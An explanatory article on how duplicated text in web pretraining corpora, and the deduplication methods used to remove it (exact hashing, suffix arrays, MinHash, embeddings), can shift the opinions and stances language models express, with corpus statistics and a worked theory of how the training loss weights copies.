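# How duplicated text in pretraining data affects the opinions and values of language models

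## Background: duplicated text, deduplication and what counts as a model's opinion

Large language models learn from trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. Some passages appear thousands of times in this text because newspapers reprint them, websites mirror them or a crawler visits the same page repeatedly. Developers delete many of the copies before training. This step, called deduplication, saves computing power and makes models less likely to repeat their training text word for word.

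Repetition may also affect which opinions a model expresses. If a model trains on one newspaper column five hundred times and on each reply to it once, it might lean towards the column's view. The rules for deleting copies would then partly determine which opinions the model gives when asked.

### How a model learns from text

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in that context. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which documents an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, notes that developers usually pass over a pretraining corpus, the large body of text a model first learns from, only once or a few times. How often a model trains on a passage therefore depends mostly on how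 many copies of it the corpus contains.

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that began in 2007. The archive is released as crawl snapshots, each a dated collection of pages, and FineWeb draws on 96 of them. Snapshots overlap heavily. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion had addresses new to the archive. In the June 2026 release, the figure was 479 million out of 2.10 billion. A page that is crawled again may have new text, as a newspaper's front page does, but very often it is unchanged. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of snapshots and had 41.4 billion left after deleting exact copies.

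Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in a way that resembles its pretraining data. Post-training on examples or feedback then turns it into an assistant. This can change how the model answers questions of opinion, so an assistant's answers are weaker evidence about the pretraining data than a base model's.

Commercial developers disclose little about deduplication. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's data-cleaning methods. Penedo and colleagues describe curation recipes as closely guarded trade secrets. Most of what outsiders know about deduplication comes from open corpora.

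### One column, three kinds of copy

Suppose a columnist writes 600 words against a night-time curfew for teenagers, and a syndicate sells the piece to 200 newspapers. If the text collected from two papers' pages is identical, the pages are exact duplicates. More often, each paper writes its own headline, and the crawler also collects that paper's menus and links to other stories. Those pages are near-duplicates, which share most of their wording but differ in details. A website might also reword the argument or translate it into Spanish. Either version is a semantic duplicate, a document with the same content in different words or another language.

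A semantic duplicate, such as a paraphrase of a column, can look much like an independent column by someone who reached the same view, but only the independent column expresses a second person's opinion. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by defining duplicates by origin. Its annotators read front-page articles from 973 American newspapers and counted two articles as duplicates if both came from one source article, however much an editor had cut. Two articles that merely shared a quotation did not count. This is probably the right definition for questions about opinion, but nobody can apply it to billions of web pages that carry no record of where their text came from, so deduplication software relies on similarity instead.

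Copies reach the web by several routes. Wire services such as the Associated Press distribute stories to member papers, and syndicates distribute columns. Such reprints made up over half the content of local newspapers in the historical American press that Silcock and colleagues studied. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found the same practice in a modern news corpus, where two copies of one story differ only in their openings, "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and "(AP) - New York officials say". Companies and governments write press releases in the hope that editors will reprint them in full. Mirrors and aggregators republish entire sites. The transcript of one speech may sit on the speaker's site, a broadcaster's site and an archive. Boilerplate, such as licences, cookie notices and automatically generated pages, also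 accounts for a great deal of repetition but expresses no opinion, so a raw count of duplicates reveals little about opinion unless someone also checks what the duplicates contain.

### How deduplication software finds copies

Exact duplicates are easy to find. The software computes a hash of each document, a short number that is the same for identical texts, and uses matching hashes to delete duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes a pipeline in which this step alone marked 67% of 38.7 billion web documents as duplicates. But changing a single character changes the hash, so if one newspaper alters a comma in the curfew column, this step misses that copy.

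Exact-substring matching looks for passages shared by documents that otherwise differ. Lee and colleagues join the whole corpus into one long sequence and build a suffix array, which lists every position in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana" the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Identical passages end up next to each other, so one scan finds them all. When two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, the software cuts the passage from one of them. This would find the column whatever menus surround it. But phrases that attribute a statement to someone often recur across documents, and Lee and colleagues warn that the method could delete just the attribution and leave the content. In opinion writing, that could make a senator's argument read as a plain assertion.

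MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, compares whole documents and tolerates small differences. The software first breaks each document into overlapping runs of n words, or n-grams. With n = 5, the sentence "the city should not impose a curfew" gives "the city should not impose", "city should not impose a" and "should not impose a curfew". If A and B are the sets of n-grams from two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

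J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of n-grams in both, divided by the number in either. Two pages that each wrap the 600-word column in 100 words of their own have a J of about 0.75. With 300 words of their own, J falls to about 0.5.

No one can compute J for every pair among billions of documents, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function assigns each n-gram a number that is effectively random, and the software keeps only the smallest number in each document. Two documents get the same smallest number when the lowest-numbered n-gram in their combined set belongs to both, and the probability of that is exactly J. The software repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into b bands of r. It flags a pair if all r numbers agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability J^r and fails to agree with probability 1 − J^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b.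 So the probability that the software detects the pair is

P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

Penedo and colleagues used 5-grams and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. These settings catch 98.8% of pairs at J = 0.85, 77% at J = 0.75 and, by the formula, about 5% at J = 0.5. If each page has 200 extra words of menus and links, they will almost certainly miss the curfew column, which they would otherwise probably catch.

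In practice, deduplication works somewhat better than that. Good text extraction strips most menus before the hashing starts, and Penedo and colleagues chose their extraction tool partly for this reason. They also link matches in chains. If page A matches C and C matches B, all three go into one duplicate cluster, and the software keeps one page from it at random. A column with hundreds of copies thus has many chances of a match. But a page can match another copy only if, in at least one band, all eight of its smallest numbers come from the column rather than the text around it. A page that is two-thirds column has about a 43% chance of this, so more than half of such pages would survive however many copies the corpus held.

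Editing lowers J as much as menus do. If an editor changes one word in every twenty, J falls to about 0.6 with 5-grams, and FineWeb's settings catch roughly one pair in five. Other developers choose different settings. *SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus deduplicated using 13-grams and a similarity threshold of 0.8, after removing punctuation and converting the text to lower case. With 13-grams, the same light edit leaves J at only about 0.2, because each changed word alters thirteen of them. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a corpus of Somali web pages deduplicated using 3-grams in 16 bands of 4. Those settings flag 63% of pairs at J = 0.5, but the software then computes J exactly for every flagged pair and treats only those at 0.8 or above as duplicates.

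Real reprints can fall far below any of these thresholds. The newspaper duplicates that Silcock and colleagues labelled had an average J of 0.23 on 5-grams, and FineWeb's settings would catch about one in nine thousand pairs at that level. The overlap is low partly because of errors in machine reading of old newsprint, which web text mostly lacks, and partly because local editors cut the articles. Digital aggregators produce noise similar to those cuts.

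Embedding-based deduplication tries to match documents by meaning. A neural network turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together, and the software deletes documents that lie too close to another. To avoid comparing every pair, the SemDeDup procedure groups the embeddings into clusters and compares only within each cluster. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using this procedure on video, with 10,000 clusters, to remove about 30% of the training data. Silcock and colleagues scored each method on the newspaper articles by how well its groups agreed with the human ones, with 100 as perfect agreement. Their network scored 91.5 and hashing scored 73.7.

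Comparing embeddings also produces false matches. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of documents at different levels of cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. It judged that 37.5% of pairs between 0.99 and 1.00 were not duplicates, and 54.5% of pairs between 0.95 and 0.96. Requiring several matches before deleting a document lowered these rates to 28% and 30%. Li and colleagues worry mainly about technical pages, which resemble one another because they share a vocabulary. Two columns about the same curfew also share a vocabulary, even if they take opposite sides, so the method may delete one opinion as a copy of the other.

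Deduplicated corpora thus still contain plenty of repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) lists near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and semantically redundant pages among what remains. What counts as repetition may even depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 web texts, altered or translated each one, and measured how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the direction of the change depended on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a text and its translation changed the parameters in increasingly similar directions. If that holds generally, training a large model on the Spanish version of the curfew column has nearly the same effect as training it on another copy of the original, whereas for a small model the translation is almost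 a new document.

### Reciting a text, taking its side, holding its values

A model trained on the curfew column many times might do three different things. It might recite the rest of the column word for word when given the opening sentence, which is memorization. It might answer no when asked whether a city should impose a curfew on teenagers. That answer is a stance, the side a model takes or leans to on a contested question. Or it might give personal liberty more weight than public order when asked about subjects the column doesn't discuss, such as bicycle helmets or surveillance at work. Only this last behaviour would suggest a value, a disposition that shows across many questions and situations.

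None of these implies the others. A model can recite a manifesto it rejects when asked, or take a side without being able to reproduce any text that supports it. There is also direct evidence that the values models state differ from those they act on. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 everyday dilemmas. Choices in the dilemmas were almost identical across models, with correlations of 0.99 or higher, but the values a model endorsed on the questionnaire matched its choices only weakly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote for 4,941 scenarios and found a similar gap, which persisted when the models reasoned explicitly first. Survey answers are therefore poor evidence of a model's values. An experiment that shifts a model's answers about curfews shows a change of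 stance, but showing a change of values would also require tests on distant subjects.

### Overweighted compared with what?

A model overweights the column if the column has more influence than it should, so the judgement depends on the baseline. Suppose the training data contains the 200 reprints and 40 posts in favour of the curfew, each written by a different resident. Then 83% of the documents oppose the curfew, but only one of the 41 authors does. Suppose also that a poll finds the town evenly split, and that a model answers against the curfew 60% of the time. The model overweights the column greatly relative to the share of authors and slightly relative to the poll. It underweights the column relative to the share of documents, because frequency matching, in which each answer gets a probability equal to its share of the text, would give 83%. Perfect deduplication would leave 41 documents,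 one per author, which would make the share of documents equal to the share of authors.

Copies carry information about readers that a count of authors leaves out. Two hundred editors chose to print the column, and many more people read it than read the 40 posts. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) adapted models to particular online news, television and radio content. The models' answers predicted survey responses on COVID-19 and consumer confidence among people who consumed those media, and the predictions were better for people who followed the media more closely. Someone who wants a model to reflect what people have read therefore has a reason to keep the copies, or at least to count them. *Olmo 3* also treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, although its pipeline deletes the copies and later repeats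 the documents that a classifier rates highly.

Public opinion differs again, because the people who publish on the web are not a representative sample of the public. Lee and colleagues point out that web collection favours English speakers who write in established forums, and misses groups who mostly communicate elsewhere. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses polls to compare models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. A researcher who uses polls still has to decide whether to poll a town, a country or everyone who might use the model.

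Expert judgement is the natural baseline for whether curfews reduce crime. If criminologists had settled that question, a model whose answer matched theirs would be performing well, even if its answer contradicted both the reprints and the poll. But criminologists have no comparable authority on how much liberty teenagers should give up for quieter streets.

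## Corpus counts: which texts are repeated, and how often

The curfew column and its 200 reprints are a made-up example. Researchers check whether real corpora contain similar cases by running deduplication software over an open corpus, counting the copies in each cluster and reading some of the clusters. Few of these counts sort copies by genre, so much more is known about duplication in general than about duplicated opinion writing.

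### The most repeated passages

C4 is a corpus of about 360 million web pages from a single crawl snapshot. Lee and colleagues found that a 61-word passage of garbled filler about wedding decoration occurs in it 61,036 times, and a notice about downloading wallpaper images occurs 40,340 times. C4's makers had already deleted repeated paragraphs, but they probably missed these passages because they compared whole paragraphs and the surrounding words varied.

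Cluster sizes are very uneven. When Lee and colleagues ran MinHash on C4, most clusters (1.8 million) contained only two pages, but 280 contained more than 5,000 each, and the largest contained 250,933. Those 280 clusters contain at least 1.6 million pages in total, almost half as many as the 3.6 million pages in the two-page clusters.

Neel and Chang (2023) describe this pattern as a power law in their survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*. This means that the number of clusters with k copies is proportional to k^−α for some constant α, so very large clusters are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Lee and colleagues plotted the sizes without fitting a curve. A power law with an α of about 2.2 would match their counts of pairs and of clusters above 5,000, but it would predict roughly twice as many duplicated pages as they found. A power law is therefore a fair loose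 description of C4, but not a reliable basis for extrapolation.

Duplication is similarly uneven in other corpora. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) counted identical 400-character stretches of text in C4 and in OpenWebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Both contain millions of stretches that occur ten or more times, and a few that occur tens of thousands of times. *CMASS* (2026) reported counts for ClimbMix, an open corpus of 553 million documents. About 40% have at least one duplicate, but only 3% have an exact one. The median duplicated document has one duplicate, while the most duplicated have thousands.

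The most duplicated texts express no opinion. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) lists the most frequent exact duplicates in several corpora. In OSCAR, a web corpus, the most common is a forum's registration notice, with 1.8 million copies. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, it is a template for citing plant names, with 213,900 copies. The largest duplicate clusters in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) have hundreds of thousands of pages each, and the published examples are sitemap notices and text from online shops.

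Even a very successful syndicated column has hundreds of copies, not hundreds of thousands, so it would never make these lists. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, is more useful because it describes clusters of duplicates by size. Small clusters are typically successive versions of one page, such as a staff list edited over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more usually contain disclaimers or terms and conditions. The report doesn't separately describe clusters of about ten to a thousand documents, where most syndicated columns, press releases and reprinted speeches would fall.

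### Why a deduplicated corpus still contains copies

The measured rate of duplication in a corpus depends on what counts as a duplicate. Elazar and colleagues found no exact duplicates in C4, but MinHash identifies about 3% of its pages as near-duplicates, and 7% of its tokens lie in passages of 50 or more tokens that occur elsewhere in the corpus. Some developers also repeat text on purpose. In The Pile, an early open corpus, 139 million of 211 million documents are exact duplicates, mainly because its makers included some sources more than once.

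In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how many near-duplicates remain in corpora that developers had already deduplicated. They ran MinHash over each whole corpus and recorded the share of documents it would remove.

| Corpus | Documents | Earlier deduplication | Share MinHash would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | Bloom filter, in 100 separate parts | 85% |
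| RefinedWeb, as rebuilt by Li, Fang and colleagues | 2.0 billion | MinHash and substring matching, in 16 parts | 45% |
| Dolma V1, without empty documents | 4.6 billion | Exact matching, whole corpus | 36% |
| RefinedWeb, official release | 968 million | MinHash and substring matching, apparently on the whole corpus | 0% |

The team that built DCLM-Baseline found that 85% of its documents were duplicates, which means that each distinct page had nearly seven versions on average. *Zyda-2* (2024), which describes a corpus assembled from other open corpora, reports a similar rate using different deduplication settings. About 80% of the documents in DCLM-Baseline were duplicates of other documents in the same corpus, as were about 80% in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb.

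Part of the explanation is that the methods define duplicates differently. Dolma's developers looked only for exact matches, so near-duplicates remained. DCLM-Baseline used a Bloom filter, which keeps a compact record of every 13-token run processed so far. It deletes a paragraph or document if more than 80% of its runs are already in the record, whichever documents they came from. MinHash compares one document with another, using 5-token runs in this test. If an editor changes one word in forty of the curfew column, about 72% of the 13-word runs survive, so the Bloom filter keeps the page. The Jaccard similarity on 5-grams is still about 0.79, and MinHash, with the settings in this test, would flag the pair about four times in five.

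Splitting the corpus probably matters more. Processing a corpus of this size all at once takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often divide it into shards and deduplicate each one separately, which means that copies in different shards are never compared. If 10,000 copies of a cookie notice fall at random into 100 shards, and the software catches every duplicate within a shard, 100 copies remain, a 99% cut. But if the 200 reprints of the curfew column are spread across the same shards, about 87 remain. Deduplicating within shards therefore removes nearly all copies of the most repetitive boilerplate but leaves a large share of the copies of a moderately syndicated text. *Olmo 3* describes a milder version of this compromise, with exact matching across the whole corpus and MinHash in 32 shards.

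FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl snapshot separately, which has a similar effect. A page that stays online for years can survive once in every snapshot that includes it, up to 96 times. *Zyda-2* reports that the number of duplicate clusters in both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu drops sharply above about 100 copies, as expected from DCLM-Baseline's 100 shards and FineWeb-Edu's 96 snapshots. One exception in DCLM-Baseline was a cluster of nearly a million pages that resembled advertisements.

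Recrawling accounts for many of these copies. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that compares pages across snapshots and keeps the most recent copy. Fewer than 20% of the pages crawled around 2020 remained. In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), MinHash and embedding-based deduplication together removed about 80% of the FineWeb pages selected for being about manufacturing. That figure includes pages that merely had similar content, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

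Combining corpora can reintroduce duplicates, since most open corpora draw on the same crawls. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a corpus built from several others, identified roughly 90 million documents from The Pile with duplicates either in The Pile itself or in the other corpora it combined. Only 35% of those duplicates were in The Pile, and the rest were in the other corpora. Even if a developer removes every duplicate within each corpus, the combined data can still contain several copies of the same page.

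Counts from a sample can badly understate how often texts are repeated in the full corpus. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of one billion tokens, almost every document appeared unique. Even in a sample of one trillion, most documents occurred no more than eight times. Li, Fang and colleagues found a similar effect in real data, where their Bloom filter removed 29% of tokens as duplicates from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion.

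Developers may see little reason to remove the remaining duplicates. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline performed well despite its duplicates, and Li, Fang and colleagues conjecture that only large amounts of duplication do harm, or that strict deduplication deletes too many good pages. But they measured performance on tasks such as question answering, so their results provide little evidence about whether the remaining copies affect a model's opinions.

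### Reprinted news and commentary

Near-duplicates are more common in news than on the web as a whole. In RealNews, a corpus of 31 million articles, Lee and colleagues identified 13.6% of articles as near-duplicates, more than four times the rate in C4.

Even this count is probably too low, because edited reprints are hard to match. Silcock and colleagues found that 19% of the duplicate pairs in their hand-labelled newspaper articles had no run of ten words in common. Their neural network searched 10 million front-page articles from old American newspapers and found 810,080 that had been reprinted, with an average of 6.4 copies each. Those copies make up about half the collection.

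They then tried the same network, without retraining, on the news portion of C4, which has around 13 million digital articles. For comparison, they ran a hashing method with 10-grams and a similarity threshold of 0.8.

| Method | Duplicate clusters | Articles in clusters | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 323,913 | 902,019 | 2.8 |
| Hashing | 30,844 | 81,994 | 2.7 |

The network found eleven times as many duplicated articles as hashing did. In a sample of 50 clusters that only the network found, 20% were errors, often updated versions of a story with new facts. The error rate was 44% for clusters that only hashing found. Errors therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and hashing at these settings misses most reprinted news.

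About 7% of the articles were in clusters, far below the share for old front pages, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. C4 comes from one snapshot, and its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, which would have eliminated many reprints. Silcock and colleagues also left out clusters of more than 1,000 articles, which tended to be templates for obituaries and crime reports. A corpus built from 96 snapshots may well contain more copies of each story, but their study did not test one.

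The amount of copying also seems to differ between national presses. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes a corpus of 5.8 million Armenian documents, mostly from news sites, from which MinHash removed 22.4%. The same settings removed only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. The Armenian team attributes the difference to the country's "news ecosystem". That is plausible, since the comparison rules out the software, but the choice of sites could also explain the difference if the crawler visited few Russian sites that reprint each other.

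All these figures count reporting and commentary together. The closest thing to a count of duplicated opinion comes from an appendix in which Lee and colleagues ranked the sites in RealNews by their share of near-duplicates. The list includes the opinion section of the *Toledo Blade*, an Ohio newspaper, where 87% of 986 pages were near-duplicates. Syndicated columns would explain this, but so would a website that stored each of the paper's own editorials at two addresses, and Lee and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The ranking also lists the sites with the most duplication, so the figure does not show how common duplication is in opinion sections generally.

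None of these counts measures how much syndicated commentary remains in an English training corpus, but measuring it looks feasible. Elazar and colleagues built a search tool that finds every document in a corpus containing a given phrase. Someone could take a few hundred syndicated columns, search for several distinctive sentences from each, and compare the number of copies with the number found for columns that only one newspaper published. Using several sentences would help to catch reprints that an editor had shortened.

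### Speeches, transcripts and books in many editions

Famous speeches must have many copies on the web. Neel and Chang give Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" as an example of a text that occurs much more often than others, but they give no count. The audits by Lee, Elazar, Li and their colleagues report duplicates by corpus, cluster or web address and have no category for transcripts, so they are little help in counting copies of podcasts, videos and broadcasts. A transcript on a broadcaster's site and the automatic captions of the same programme could differ in punctuation, speaker names and misheard words, so a MinHash search might well miss the match.

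The one clear case of repeated political speech is deliberate. The training data that *K2-V2* describes include debates of the European Parliament in two forms. One is a set of transcripts with 670 million words, and the other is a 666-million-word set that places translations of the same passage side by side, in as many as eleven languages in the published example. A member's argument for a fishing quota may therefore occur many times, in translations that MinHash can't match and that no count of near-duplicates would include. The developers presumably wanted the translations for their language content, not their politics. The two sets make up only about 0.02% of the words in the corpus.

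Books raise the same problem within one language. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 298,102 Polish documents from before 1918, many of them scans of old editions. MinHash found only 411 clusters of near-duplicates, and deleting the extra copies removed 0.2% of the text. But MinHash can't match a clean modern transcription with a scan in the original spelling, because the two share too few exact word sequences. It also can't match a poem with an anthology that contains it. When the researchers later checked 2,944 documents for this kind of overlap, about 6% had at least half of their text elsewhere in the corpus.

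Scripture and political classics have the same features to a greater degree. The Bible exists in many English translations, and it appears as whole books, single chapters and verses quoted in sermons. Most of these would be counted as new documents, so a low duplicate count for such a text would be weak evidence that a model rarely trains on it.

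## Theory: how the training objective weights a repeated text

The number of copies of a text shows how often a model might train on it, but the training objective determines how much weight those copies have. In the simplest case, each copy counts in full. Real models depart from that case in ways that matter for their opinions.

### Each copy counts in full

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss. For each token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the document's loss is the sum of theirs. Suppose document i occurs n_i times in a corpus of N documents, and the model gives it probability p_i. Writing q_i = n_i/N for its share of the corpus, the average loss per document is

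L = −Σ q_i log p_i = −Σ q_i log q_i + Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

The sum −Σ q_i log q_i depends only on the corpus, so training can't change it. The sum Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p_i = q_i for every document. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each document a probability equal to its share of the corpus, copies included. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote a document, so 400 copies of one column have the same weight as 400 columns by different people.

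The same argument applies to single tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) expresses the ideal prediction for a token as the number of times the context occurs followed by that token, divided by the number of times the context occurs. This frequency matching is the natural baseline for judging whether a model gives a repeated text more or less weight than its share.

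Suppose 1,000 documents discuss whether a city should make its buses free. Four hundred authors each wrote one piece against the idea, and 200 each wrote one in favour. Another author wrote a column in favour that appears on 400 websites. Suppose also that every document contains the words "on free buses, the council should vote", followed by "yes" or "no". "Yes" follows in 600 of the 1,000 documents, so the loss on that word is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. Yet only 201 of the 601 authors, or 33%, are in favour.

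The gradient, the change a text would make to the model's parameters, leads to the same figure. If the model currently gives "yes" a probability of p, each document that says "yes" pushes the score for "yes" up in proportion to 1 − p, and each document that says "no" pushes it down in proportion to p. With 600 "yes" documents and 400 "no" documents, the pushes balance when 600(1 − p) = 400p, which gives p = 0.6. With k copies of the column instead of 400, they balance at p = (200 + k)/(600 + k), which is 33% for one copy, 43% for 100 and 50% for 200.

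Here n_i is the number of times the model trains on a document, which may differ from the number of copies on the web. *K2-V2* deduplicated its corpus and then upsampled it, deliberately repeating chosen documents, to control the proportions of its training data directly.

As a prediction about text, 60% is correct, because 60% of the documents in this corpus favour free buses. It is misleading only if someone reads it as the share of authors who favour them, or as a measure of how strong the case for them is.

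### How 60% becomes nearly 100%

If the model chose its answers at random according to these probabilities, four users in ten would get "no". Developers often make a model favour its likelier tokens by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. The model then raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The 60% for "yes" becomes 69% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 0.2 and 98% at T = 0.1. A model that always chooses the likeliest token answers "yes" every time.

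After perfect deduplication, "yes" would have a probability of 33%, and the same model would answer "no" every time. The answer switches at 200 copies, so a deduplication rule that left 190 copies of the column would produce the opposite answer from one that left 210, even though the probabilities would be almost identical.

Some amplification may also happen inside the model. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can turn small differences in frequency into disproportionately large differences in output. The analysis covered systems that recommend products, songs and videos, so the result is a reason to check for the same effect in opinions, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

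Exact copies have a further advantage when the model writes at length. The free-bus column makes up 40% of the documents, all with the same wording, while each article against free buses is worded differently and makes up only 0.1%. If there were only 100 copies of the column, most documents would oppose free buses, but the column would still be 100 times as likely as any other single text. A model could therefore recite the column readily while leaning towards the other side when asked a direct question.

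The same effect can distort measurements. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) considers a corpus in which each problem has one correct and one incorrect solution, and the incorrect one can take any of N forms. A frequency-matching model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each incorrect form 0.5/N. If the correct solution is compared with just one incorrect form, the model will seem to prefer the truth, although it has only matched frequencies. Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the incorrect forms, so that frequency matching scores exactly 0.5. Similarly, a test of the free-bus model has to add up the probabilities of the many ways of saying "yes" and the many ways of saying "no" before comparing the result with 60%. If the test compares only a sentence from the column with a sentence from one opponent, the column's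 sentence will be much more probable, even if the model would usually answer "no".

### Readers who discount copies, and readers who don't

Judging whether free buses are a good idea is a different task from predicting text. Suppose a reader starts undecided and thinks each author has a 51% chance of being right. Each independent author then multiplies the odds in favour of their own position by 51/49. If the reader treats all 1,000 documents as independent, the 200 extra documents in favour make the odds about 3,000 to 1 in favour. If the reader counts the columnist once, opponents outnumber supporters by 199, and the odds are about 2,900 to 1 against. These odds are so extreme because the calculation assumes that different authors are independent, which real authors are not, but the example shows that counting copies as separate evidence can reverse a reader's conclusion.

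Counting each source once isn't always right, because reprints sometimes add information. A local editor may check a claim or add facts about the town's own buses. For sources whose errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula from earlier work by Clemen and Winkler. In that case k sources are worth

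k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Four hundred exact copies have ρ = 1 and are worth one source. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth two, and even at ρ = 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten. The training objective weights every document as if ρ were 0, while a rule that keeps one copy from each cluster treats ρ as 1. For a lightly edited column, keeping one copy is much closer to the truth.

Counting each source once can be the worse choice when reports from one source contain separate information. Shao and colleagues set the reliability and dependence of reports in advance, so they could calculate the correct probability for each case they gave to models. When reports from the same source erred independently, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once moved their answers further from the correct probability, although both models followed the instruction almost perfectly.

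People often fail to discount copies, which economists call correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) paid participants to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. Participants received computer A's estimate, plus three reports that each averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. If A's estimate is 160 and the others' are 80, the participant receives 160, 120, 120 and 120. Someone who simply averages these numbers answers 130, which gives A's estimate too much weight because all four include it. Someone who first works out that the other three estimates were 80 answers 100.

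In an online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report the results on a scale from 0, for someone who removes the overlap completely, to 1, for someone who ignores it. The median was 0.68 among the 47 participants who received overlapping reports, which corresponds to an answer of about 120 in this example, and 0.05 in a comparison group whose reports did not overlap. Higher pay barely changed the median (0.65), but it fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. In the journal version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) therefore attribute much of the neglect of overlap to the problem's complexity. They had also found this neglect in a more natural setting, where participants forecast German economic growth after reading two newspaper articles with related forecasts.

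Correlation neglect gives power to people whose views spread widely. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model a social network whose members don't allow for repetition in what they hear. A member's influence on the group then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, a model of media ownership, similarly argues that the owner of several outlets can manipulate readers who judge each outlet correctly on its own but overlook the links between them. This power grows with the number of outlets, but readers' limited attention restrains it.

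The free-bus columnist is in a similar position. The column has 400 times the weight of any one opponent's article in the training loss, only because 400 sites carry it. The limit on attention is much weaker for a model, which may train on every copy that deduplication leaves in, while few people would read the same column on 400 sites.

The comparison with people is limited because the standard pretraining loss has no step that compares documents and lowers the weight of copies. Participants in the simpler experiment did discount the overlap, so they could correct for it when they noticed it.

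A trained model may still discount copies that appear together in its prompt. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. When a note said the three were reprints of one wire story, it still accepted 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% without the note and none with it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But a pretraining corpus rarely labels a column as a reprint, and its copies are usually scattered among unrelated documents, so a model's ability to discount copies in a prompt is weak evidence of how pretraining weighted them.

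### Why a real model may depart from its counts

The derivation describes a model that can fit any pattern in its corpus, and it applies only to contexts that occur in that corpus. A user's question about free buses probably doesn't occur there word for word, so the model has to generalise, and the counts alone don't determine how it does so.

The most important complication is that a model can tie a text to its setting. The 400 copies share a headline, an author's name and a style. A model that recognises these can predict "yes" with near certainty inside the column and still predict "yes" only a third of the time elsewhere, which matches the other 600 documents. Its answer to a new question then depends on how much the question resembles the column's setting. As a rough description, let λ be the weight that the model gives to that setting. The probability of "yes" is

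λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1/3.

With λ = 0.4, the column's share of the documents, the result is the original 60%. With λ = 0, it is 33%, about what it would be without the column. The most likely answer changes from "no" to "yes" as λ falls below 0.25. A prompt in the form of a newspaper headline might raise λ, and a plain question from a user might lower it. Two models trained on the same data could therefore give different answers, and so could one model asked in two ways.

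Repeating a passage also has less effect as the model learns it. The push from each further copy is proportional to 1 − p, so when the model gives every word of the column a probability of 99%, another copy changes almost nothing. In an appendix, Kazdan and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a learner that predicts a pattern perfectly after one example, so the remaining 399 copies would teach it nothing.

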